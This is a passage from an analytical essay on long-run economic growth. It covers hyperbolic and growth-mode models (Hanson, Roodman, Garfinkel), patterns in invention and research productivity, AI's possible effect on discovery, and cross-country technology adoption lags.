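| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually outgrows the old one. Hanson's formula includes a setting for how sharply one mode replaces another. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, perhaps because the two competed for land and labor. Industry replaced farming gradually, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. The formula's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in 2004, but the formula should fit better because it has more adjustable numbers.

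Hanson then estimated how quickly output would double in a new growth mode if the speedup resembled earlier ones. Farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 145 times as fast as farming output. Hunting output, in turn, doubled about 150 times as fast as the size of animal brains, which took 34 million years to double. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

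This estimate is imprecise, though Hanson called it "remarkably precise". It rests on three ratios, one of which concerns brains rather than economies. His other version, which adds four exponential curves, gives possible doubling times from about three weeks to four years.

The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120. In a later blog post, *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson describes the next transition as overdue and expects it within a century or so.

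We can now check part of the preferred version, in which the economy's doubling time falls from about 15 years in 2000 toward 6.3 years, and the industrial mode becomes dominant in 2020. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so growth has slowed rather than speeding up as the model required.

### Roodman's random histories

Another way to deal with the bumps in the record is to treat them as chance. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, kept the hyperbolic curve but added random shocks:

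growth rate of output = s × Y^B + d + random shock

Y is world output, s sets the overall speed, and d allows for gradual losses, such as forgotten knowledge. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average, but if B is above zero, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger. Shocks have lasting effects because an economy shrunk by a plague also grows more slowly afterward.

For output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then simulates thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the work, describes one simulated economy that takes off before 3000 BC and others that still have not done so by AD 5000. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 1527. If the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range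 of 16 years either side.

In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. This figure assumes that the equation is exactly right and will stay so, which means it can't be used to judge the real odds. Roodman gives several reasons why growth would depart from the curve before output became infinite. One is that innovations take time to spread, whereas in the equation every improvement is immediately available everywhere. In a version of the model in which the economy uses up natural resources, output shoots upward and then collapses. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

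The model also predicts past output poorly. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated forward, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of simulations fitted to earlier data, while every data point since 1990 was unusually low. If the shocks were random, high and low values would be mixed together. The pattern suggests that something changed with industrialization and again in the twentieth century.

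Another problem appears when the model is fitted to data going back to 1 million BC. It then implies that early humans had a 97.8% chance of never achieving lasting growth. Our ancestors may have been very lucky, but it seems more likely that one equation cannot describe both *Homo erectus* and the modern economy.

### Garfinkel's objections and the replies

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that there is very little evidence for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. A singularity here means the date at which the formula reaches infinity. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted a curve to population up to 1700, he estimated the power corresponding to Roodman's B at between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1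 but includes zero, which means ordinary exponential growth.

He finds it at least as plausible that growth rose once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, for reasons largely unrelated to a long-running trend. Farming societies grew largely by clearing land and spreading crops and animals, and depended on muscle and firewood for energy. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organized research. One equation with fixed parameters probably wouldn't describe both. Some of the growth after 1500 also had an unusual cause, since potatoes and corn from the Americas allowed the Old World to feed many more people.

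Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, provides some support for a break. He could not fit world population since 10,000 BC with a single curve, so he used one up to about 1700 and another for the next three centuries. Where the two meet, population rises about four times as fast on the second curve. He attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels. That explanation fits the timing poorly because, as Garfinkel points out, coal mattered little to world growth until the nineteenth century.

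Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Garfinkel that growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. With 170 million people in AD 1, there would have been only about 13,000 people in 10,000 BC, far too few. But he accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration within that period. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a far more believable hundredfold increase over the earlier 10,000 years.

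Christiano nevertheless prefers continuous acceleration because it needs fewer adjustable parameters than a series of separate growth modes, and because growth after 1500 does not look like a clean switch from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting several centuries need not look clean.

Roodman objected that much of Garfinkel's essay tests whether the growth rate was exactly proportional to population, as Kremer assumed. This is the case where B, the exponent on population in the growth formula, equals 1. The formula reaches infinity in a finite time whenever B is above zero, so ruling out a value of 1 does not rule out this kind of accelerating growth. Garfinkel agreed, and Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in bursts.

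Garfinkel's argument about the data is stronger. The early estimates are too weak to distinguish a noisy hyperbolic curve from a few separate jumps, so the choice depends heavily on which story seemed more plausible beforehand. But the choice matters less for the future than it might seem, because a history of separate jumps also leaves room for another, as Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth* and as Hanson's model allows. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more, depending on one's starting assumptions. However, two cases are a very small sample, and they provide almost no evidence about when the next jump would come.

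### Why the projected dates differ

Researchers have fitted accelerating curves to much the same history and got dates more than a thousand years apart for when the curves become infinite. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) got the same date for population and output.

| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1 to the 1950s | 2026 |
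| Hanson's hyperbolic curve | Output from 2 million BC | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman, preferred version | Output from 10,000 BC | 2047 |
| Roodman, every year after 1950 included | Output from 1 million BC | 2060 |
| Roodman, one figure per decade after 1950 | Output from 1 million BC | 2041 |
| Roodman | Population from 10,000 BC | 2175 |
| Yakovenko, earlier curve | Population, 10,000 BC to 1700 | 3130 |
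| Yakovenko, later curve | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

Most of the disagreement comes from one feature of the mathematics. Ignoring shocks and losses, the time left on a hyperbolic curve is:

years until infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

A curve fitted to faster growth therefore reaches infinity sooner. Population grew by about 0.2% a year in the centuries before 1750, so the data up to then put infinity hundreds of years away or more. By the 1960s it was growing by 2% a year, which puts infinity about 50 years away when B is 1. Many of the estimated dates fall in the first half of this century mostly because population and output grew so fast in the twentieth.

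Kremer's regression shows that the early data do little to restrict the predicted date of infinite population. With b set at his estimate, a curve that starts from the actual population in AD 1 reaches infinity around 1120. Starting from AD 1000 gives 1720, from 1500 gives 1949, and from 1750 gives 2015. If population had followed the curve, every starting point would have given the same date.

Roodman's date depends little on the ancient figures, such as the size of the economy in 10,000 BC. When he multiplied the earliest figures by about 2.7, and later ones by less, the median moved from 2047 to 2043. Dividing by the same amounts moved it to 2050. These tests do not answer Garfinkel's doubts about whether growth was accelerating before industry.

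Recent growth is a bigger problem. With B at 0.55, output reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 only if the economy was growing by roughly 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth had averaged about 3.7% since 2000. Putting that rate into the formula moves the date to the late 2060s, and the date keeps getting later as long as growth doesn't accelerate.

These series are good evidence that growth rates can change enormously, so we shouldn't assume that the steady growth of the last two centuries will continue, but they are poor evidence for any particular date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent lack of it, and we can't decide from the data. Even a curve that fits well for centuries can fail decades before the date at which it reaches infinity. Population growth peaked almost 60 years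 before von Foerster's doomsday and about 80 years before Johansen and Sornette's projected date.

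## Records of inventions and why they came close together

Records of inventions can help explain why radio, television, the internet, smartphones and AI all appeared within about 130 years, which figures for world population and output can't do. The records suggest that the five technologies are closely related, because engineers made the later ones from components developed for the earlier ones.

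### From electromagnetism to AI

James Clerk Maxwell predicted electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in a laboratory in the late 1880s. Marconi was sending radio signals within a decade. Early radio mostly carried Morse code. Broadcasting voices and music became practical with the vacuum tube, a device that strengthens a weak signal by using it to control a larger current. Lee de Forest made the key version in 1906. Electronic television needed tubes too, including a large one for the screen. Tubes can also switch currents on and off, which is enough to do arithmetic. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, contained about 18,000 of them.

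The transistor, which Bell Labs demonstrated in 1947, did the same jobs as the vacuum tube with much less space, heat and power. By the early 1960s manufacturers could put several transistors on one chip of silicon. As chips became cheaper, it became worthwhile to link computers into networks and eventually to build computers into mobile phones.

Progress in AI also depended on components that came later. Researchers were building simple neural networks, which learn from examples, in the 1950s. The approach clearly outperformed other methods at image recognition only in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million labeled pictures. The pictures came from the internet, and the training ran on two graphics chips designed for video games.

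The five technologies were therefore not five independent events. If each had been equally likely to appear at any time in the past 300,000 years, independently of the others, the chance of all five falling within the last 130 years would be about 1 in 65 quadrillion. If the other four were bound to follow soon after radio, the chance would be about 1 in 2,300. Neither assumption is realistic, but the difference shows how much of the apparent coincidence comes from counting one development five times.

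The steps did not come steadily faster either. The transistor came about 40 years after de Forest's tube, Robert Noyce's microchip patent followed 14 years later, in 1961, and the 2012 result came 51 years after that. Someone else might choose different steps and get a different pattern.

Shared components can't be the whole explanation, though. Airplanes, plastics and antibiotics also date from the last 130 years, and none of them began with the vacuum tube. Something must have made the whole period unusually inventive.

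### Prerequisites and simultaneous discovery

People can have an idea for a machine long before anyone can make it work. Crawford's *Why progress was so slow, for so long* gives the example of the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. English royal documents mentioned the idea in 1636, and people had used water mills to grind grain since antiquity. But threshing needs more delicacy than grinding, and many machines of the 1700s bruised the grain or broke. Around 1800, one workman, Stevenson, had reportedly built almost all the threshing machines in England. Threshing machines came into wide use only after machine shops, set up to make steam engines, could produce accurate parts and railways could deliver the machines.

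Once the prerequisites are in place, several people often make the same invention at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for a telephone on February 14, 1876. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce developed the microchip separately in 1958 and 1959. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker made a transistor in Paris in 1948, before they knew of the one at Bell Labs. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases.

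Two people invented the telephone in the same year. That is much less surprising if many people were already working on related problems than if the invention depended on a genius of a kind born once a century. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of US patents and found that one of Bell's early patents closely resembled four telegraph patents from the previous five years.

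A list of duplicate inventions doesn't tell us how many inventions had only one inventor. Inventions counted as duplicates can also differ. Kilby joined the parts of his chip with fine wires, while Noyce's design was much easier to manufacture. Individuals can clearly affect the quality of an invention and shift its date by a few years, but it is hard to believe that the world would have waited decades for a telephone without Bell.

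### Recombination

If inventors make new things out of existing ones, each success gives them more to work with. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built an economic model of this process. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, illustrates it with an example that starts with 100 ideas, which can form 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1% of pairs are useful. Each useful pair becomes a new idea, and inventors then test every pair they have not already tried. The table continues the count, rounding down each time.

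| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Growth is slow for several rounds and then explodes. At $1 million a pair, testing would cost about $1.6 trillion in round six, less than a tenth of US output in 2020, and $153 trillion in round seven, about seven times that year's output. From then on, there are always more possibilities than anyone can afford to test, so research resources limit progress. Weitzman therefore argues that the ultimate limit to growth is people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

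The model can therefore produce a long slow period, a burst and then steady growth, without any change in human ability. But it assumes that the share of pairs that are useful never falls. In 2021 Charles Jones dropped that assumption and assumed instead that a new combination matters only if it beats the best existing one. In the essay's version of his model, an inventor needs on average two attempts to find an improvement when starting from nothing, about six at a productivity level of 1, and more than 3 million at a level of 5. In Jones's model this rising difficulty offsets the rapid increase in possible combinations, so growth stays steady.

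US patents offer some direct evidence of recombination. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) found that 77% of patents granted between 1790 and 2010 had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% in recent years. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but roughly 60% of patents still introduced a new combination of codes.

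When examiners create a patent code, they also apply it to any older patents that fit, so a category named only recently can have a nineteenth-century starting date. These dates therefore don't establish that fundamentally new technologies nearly stopped appearing in 1870. The steady flow of new combinations is the more convincing result.

### Science, markets and population

Recombination explains how inventions build on one another, but not why the burst came when it did. Mokyr (2010), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the Study of Innovation*, emphasizes a change in how Europeans gathered and shared knowledge in the century before the Industrial Revolution. Earlier craftsmen brewed beer without understanding yeast and made steel without a theory of metals. They could improve a technique by trial and error, but they had little idea which experiments were worth trying. Better theory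 ruled out many dead ends. It also suggested methods, such as bleaching cloth with newly discovered chlorine, that craftsmen were unlikely to find by adjusting old ones.

Finding out what other people knew also became easier. Mokyr calls the difficulty of doing so the "access cost" and credits its decline to printing, the habit of publishing scientific results and, much later, the internet. Easier access allowed people to specialize, because nobody had to master a whole field to use its results.

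Crawford gives more weight to feedback between knowledge, investment and market size. A larger market lets a firm spread the cost of an invention over more customers, and the resulting wealth pays for more research and better transport and makes markets larger still. Population growth adds potential inventors, as in Kremer's model. Mokyr, by contrast, denies that growing foreign trade created the technological side of the modern economy.

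For the five technologies in the opening puzzle, Mokyr's explanation seems better for the beginning of the chain and Crawford's for the later steps. Nobody was likely to stumble on radio without a theory of invisible waves, while chip factories are so expensive that they make sense only with a huge number of customers. We can't measure precisely how much each cause contributed because science, markets and population all grew together.

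### Kurzweil's milestones

Some writers have tried to measure the speed of invention directly by listing important events and calculating the gaps between them. The best-known attempt is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where the inventor Ray Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps shrinking from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the Web.

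Kurzweil argues that his own choice of events does not matter, because 15 lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same trend. But the compilers could all share a bias toward recent events, which people remember in more detail. They might list radio, television and the transistor separately while reducing the whole sixteenth century to "the Reformation".

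The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows that this habit is enough to produce the line. Suppose a compiler covers all of history by choosing one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is 90% of the time since the earlier event, which gives a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes even though the calculation uses no information about the speed of invention. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, likewise wonders whether the apparent speedup comes from the way people allocate memory to the past.

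The line also has the shape of hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity on the date the compiler's record ends. Someone who followed the same rule in 1600 would have found events speeding up toward a peak in 1600. Kurzweil accepts part of this. In an email printed in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he agreed that it isn't valid to extend a line on a plot with two logarithmic scales. He bases his forecasts on trends in computing instead.

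The physicist Theodore Modis combined the lists into 28 milestones, which Kurzweil also plotted, but Modis became a critic. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) accused Kurzweil of neglecting to check data and estimate uncertainties. Modis later calculated in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and judged that none had occurred. This test is shaky because a future compiler could easily add the smartphone or modern AI to the list.

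Lists of events can also support the opposite conclusion. The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued that innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* treats this claim with as much scorn as Kurzweil's. Huebner measured innovations per person, which can decline while the time between inventions keeps falling, as long as population grows fast enough.

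The archaeological record described earlier is still strong evidence that invention has sped up. Kurzweil's line adds very little to that evidence, because it would appear whether or not invention had sped up.

### Breakthrough patents

Patents are a better source than lists of famous events because clerks recorded them at the time. Simple counts are still misleading, since most patents are minor. Kelly and colleagues therefore analyzed the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They gave more weight to words that were rare in earlier patents, then scored how similar each patent was to those before and after it:

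importance = similarity to patents in the next 10 years / similarity to patents in the previous 5 years

An important patent is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later became common. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition resembles earlier patents as much as later ones, so it scores lower for importance.

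The measure works reasonably well. About 250 historically famous patents ranked at the 74th percentile on average, compared with the 54th when Kelly and colleagues used citations from later patents instead. Most of that advantage disappears after adjusting for differences between years. Some important inventions also score badly, including pasteurization and Morse code, which are both in the bottom 20%.

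Kelly and colleagues counted the top 10% of patents as breakthroughs and divided the number in each year by the US population. They found three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included telephones and electric light. The second, from 1920 to 1935, included plastics and chemicals. The third, from 1985 to the end of the data, included computing, genetics and telecommunications.

These waves do not look like smooth acceleration. However, the United States had about seven times as many people in 2000 as in 1870, so the same rate per person means seven times as many breakthroughs a year. The method also subtracts each year's average importance to allow for changes in language, so the index would not rise if all patents became more important together. And a surge in software patents could look like a breakthrough because software patents resemble one another. The index is good evidence that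 invention comes in waves, but it is less reliable for comparing their sizes.

### The case for 1870 to 1970

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century after 1870 changed American life more than any other period. In 1870 most households carried their own water, burned wood or coal and traveled no faster than a horse or train. By 1970 the typical home had running water, electricity, central heating, a telephone and a television, and jets crossed the country in hours. Many of these changes could happen only once. Indoor plumbing permanently replaced carrying water, and airliners have not become much faster since the late 1950s.

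In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), the scientist and historian Vaclav Smil places the peak of invention in an earlier and shorter period than Gordon does, from 1867 to 1914. During those years inventors developed practical electric generators, steam turbines, the internal combustion engine, radio and the synthesis of ammonia for fertilizer. We still depend on improved versions of most of them. The two arguments are compatible because Smil is mainly interested in when the inventions appeared, and Gordon in when they changed people's lives, which was often decades later.

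Kelly and colleagues accept that productivity growth has slowed but consider the current wave of innovation comparable to the earlier ones, according to Poets&Quants (2019). Both can be true, because a patent on computer memory may inspire thousands of others without improving daily life as much as a sewer does. Gordon makes a strong case that, by the mid-2010s, recent inventions had done less for living standards than earlier ones. He does not show that fewer inventions were appearing, and his book came out too early to tell us much about modern AI.

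### Research effort and results

Even a steady flow of inventions may require more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple relationship:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. On this measure, US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s. Productivity growth slowed somewhat over the same period, so productivity growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

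Bloom and colleagues looked at particular technologies because researchers might be doing as well as ever on each product while spreading themselves over more products. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law, but keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields. In medicine, Thorstad cites a fall from over 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

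Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends largely on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define it as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that after 25 doublings a chip is over 30 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first. Needing about 18 times as many researchers to achieve that hardly looks like failure. Bloom and colleagues themselves say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

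Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measure ideas separately from growth by tracking the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this link stayed fairly steady, but the growth that remained after accounting for patents fell. The study's weakness is that a patent does not represent a fixed amount of invention, and firms may have started patenting smaller advances.

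Research on "disruptive" work supports that worry. The usual measure counts a paper or patent as disruptive if later ones cite it without citing the work it built on. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 105 studies in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, and most found a decline. In one of them, the disruptive share of scientific papers fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Some of the people who collected the studies also wrote the best-known one reporting the decline, and critics argue that the trend comes partly from flaws in citation data. Still, the number of major advances staying flat while research increased hugely fits the findings of Bloom and colleagues well.

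### AI and the rate of discovery

AI could matter here by supplying more research effort than population growth can. So far the clearest effect is on the number of papers. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) cites evidence that researchers who use AI publish more but concentrate on established topics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways to measure research productivity and finds that they do not rise and fall together. If AI makes papers easier to write, a rise in their number is weak evidence of faster discovery.

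In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data behind an early study that had seemed to provide better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), whose author had been a doctoral student there, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with AI.

Some fields show more promising signs. Wu and colleagues list a study that found AI research becoming more disruptive after 2014, though another found AI patents becoming less disruptive up to 2020. AI has also solved open problems in mathematics. Computers can check a proof without a clinical trial or a factory, so progress in mathematics may be faster than in most of technology.

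In Weitzman's terms, AI could let researchers test far more combinations. But copies of similar models may contribute less than the same number of independent researchers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* describes tests in chemistry and physics in which leading models from four companies tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations above 0.8.

The economic effect also depends on who is right about the slowdown. If Bloom and colleagues are right, adding AI researchers should raise growth, but effective research effort would have to keep rising by about 5% a year just to keep growth from falling. If Fort and colleagues are right, the main obstacle lies outside research, and EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* questions whether more researchers would solve the problem in that case.

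## Cross-country data on adoption since 1800

Technologies often reached a country decades after they were invented. This delay is called the adoption lag. Patents can date the invention, but few governments recorded when their country's first truck or telephone arrived. Many did publish how many trucks or telephones the country had each year, and economists have found a way to estimate the arrival date from those figures.

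### Working backward from usage

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, applied this method to 15 technologies in 166 countries. It relies on the fact that use of a technology grows fast in percentage terms just after it arrives, then more slowly. In their model this happens because new versions keep appearing and countries go on using the old ones alongside them. The second version doubles the range in use, while the fifty-first adds only 2%. Leaving out adjustments for the size and income of the economy, the equation is:

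ln(use) = level + b × t + c × ln(t − T)

Here t is the current year and T is the year the technology arrived. The growth rate of use is therefore b + c/(t − T). If c is 1, the second term adds 10 percentage points to annual growth 10 years after arrival, but 2 points after 50 years. A country where growth is still slowing sharply must have got the technology recently.

Comin and Hobijn estimate b and c from American data, which they trust most, and assume that both are the same in every country. Only the level and T differ between countries. The level reflects how much of the technology a country uses and doesn't affect the estimate of when the technology arrived. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

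Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft illustrates the method with steam and motor ships. The model dates their arrival to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The lags from the first American steamboat patent, in 1788, are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. The model gives Japan a later date than Argentina, even though Japan had more shipping, because Japan's curve was steeper.

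The Japanese date is clearly wrong, because NYK, Japan's largest shipping line, had been running steamships since 1885. The equation fits Japan badly because it can't account for the Second World War, which destroyed most of the country's merchant fleet. Individual estimates can be decades off, so the averages are more reliable.

The average lag was 45 years in the published paper and 47 in the draft, where the median was 35. In the draft, technologies invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after invention, on average. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the speedup began long before digital technology. Lags can't keep shrinking at a constant rate, however. Later studies estimate a lag of about six years for the internet, and at the draft's rate the lag would fall to zero for a technology invented in the late 1990s.

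A country's adoption lag can change over time. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted pre-1950 technologies later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries. In Comin and Hobijn's model, each extra year of lag lowers income per person by about 2%, so a country that adopted every technology 35 years after the United States would be half as rich for that reason alone. They estimate that lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries.

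### Earlier arrival, wider gaps in use

A technology can arrive early in a country and still be little used there. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured this with the level in the equation. They compared each country's intensity of use with the average for 17 rich countries, a group they call Western though it includes Japan. Their data cover 25 technologies and 139 countries, with an average lag of 42 years.

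An earlier version, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), gives an example of the adoption delay shrinking while the gap in use grew. Steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years after Britain, while personal computers reached Vietnam only 11 years after the United States. But relative to the size of their economies, Britain used about 2.5 times as much shipping as Indonesia, and the United States used about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

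Across the whole sample, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption fell by about 0.8% for each later year of invention in Western countries and by about 1.1% elsewhere, so the two groups' lags converged. But the gap in how intensively they used new technologies widened. In the 2017 regression, estimated non-Western use is 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and 25% for one invented in 1980.

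This seems to conflict with the finding in Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year. Both can be true, because poorer countries caught up somewhat on each technology as it aged but settled further behind on the newer ones.

Comin and Mestieri argue that these trends explain much of the gap in income. Western countries were 1.9 times as rich as the others in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. When they put the estimated lags and intensities into a model of growth, the gap in the model widened by a factor of 2.9, compared with 3.9 in reality. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low intensity in the twentieth. We can't tell from the model why poorer countries used the technologies less, because taxes, bad roads and scarce credit would all look the same in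 these data.

### The 2026 study

Fink and colleagues added six technologies to this work: solar power, wind power, electric cars, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Their study is background research for the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The average lag was 41 years. Most of the data and nearly all of the method are the same as in the earlier work, so this result doesn't independently confirm the earlier averages.

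In the table, an intensity of 100% means the average for the 17 advanced economies.

| Technology | Invention year used | Countries | Average lag (years) | Average intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 25 | 117 | 86% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 38 | 119 | 62% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 38 | 75 | 74% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 29 | 51 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 | 28% |
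| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 | 24% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 86 | 65 | 57% |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 39 | 28 | 57% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 24 | 14 | 76% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 | 81% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 71 | 14 | 43% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 | 37 | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| Wind power | 1978 | 32 | 23 | 99% |
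| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 44% |
| 2G | 1991 | 23 | 8 | 111% |
| 3G | 2001 | 43 | 7 | 98% |
| 4G | 2009 | 32 | 2 | 135% |

Taken alone, differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries account for 28%.

The study's headline figure of 53% for intensity of use in developing economies appears to be the average over all 1,275 usable estimates, including 347 from advanced economies, which average 100% by construction. Without those 347, the figure falls to about 43%. Corrected the same way, Comin and Mestieri's similar figure falls from 47% to about 36%.

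The 15-year lag given for technologies invented after 2000 is also doubtful. Only 3G and 4G are that recent, and their average lags are seven and two years. Fifteen years is closer to the average for all the technologies invented since 1950, which is 16 or 17 years.

### Extending the trend to 2022

Fink and colleagues summarize the decline in lags with a regression:

ln(lag) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (invention year − 1820)

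For an invention of 1820, the equation gives a lag of e^4.35, or about 77 years. For one of 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, it gives e^(4.35 − 0.0111 × 202) = e^2.11, or about eight years. The lag halves about every 62 years (ln(2)/0.0111).

They also ran the regression separately for advanced and developing economies. The table gives the lag in years from each equation.

| Invention year | World | Advanced | Developing |
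|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 77 | 39 | 94 |
| 1900 | 32 | 23 | 35 |
| 1980 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2022 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The values in the last two columns meet around 1980 and then cross. For 2022, the equations imply that new technologies reach poor countries two years before they reach rich ones, and that rich countries wait longer than the world as a whole. This is very hard to believe. The lines cross because lags started out longer in developing economies and so had further to fall, but that decline is not evidence of what happens once lags are short.

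Another regression in the study uses only the technologies invented after 1990, which are 2G, 3G and 4G. It gives a lag of about a year and a half for 2022, a fifth of the first estimate. But these three are successive upgrades to one system, so engineers could often put the new equipment on existing towers.

The choice between eight years and one and a half matters little for AI chatbots, because software that runs over the internet now reaches other countries almost immediately. According to Fink and colleagues, about three-quarters of ChatGPT's traffic came from outside the United States within a month of its launch.

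### How far to trust the short lags

Fink and colleagues obtained usable estimates for only 57% of 2,233 combinations of country and technology. They discarded the rest because the model put arrival more than ten years before the invention, or because the lag was not statistically significant. This filter removes lags that are badly underestimated, since they imply impossibly early arrival dates, but can keep lags that are badly overestimated. Lags close to zero are also less likely to be significant, so the filter probably removes some of the quickest arrivals too.

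The filter can change results a great deal. For fertilizer, Comin and Mestieri had 92 usable estimates, with average intensity at 38% of the Western level. Fink and colleagues had 20, with an average of 95%. The averages differ because a different set of countries passed the filter, not because farmers in poor countries more than doubled their relative use of fertilizer between the two studies.

#### When the counting started

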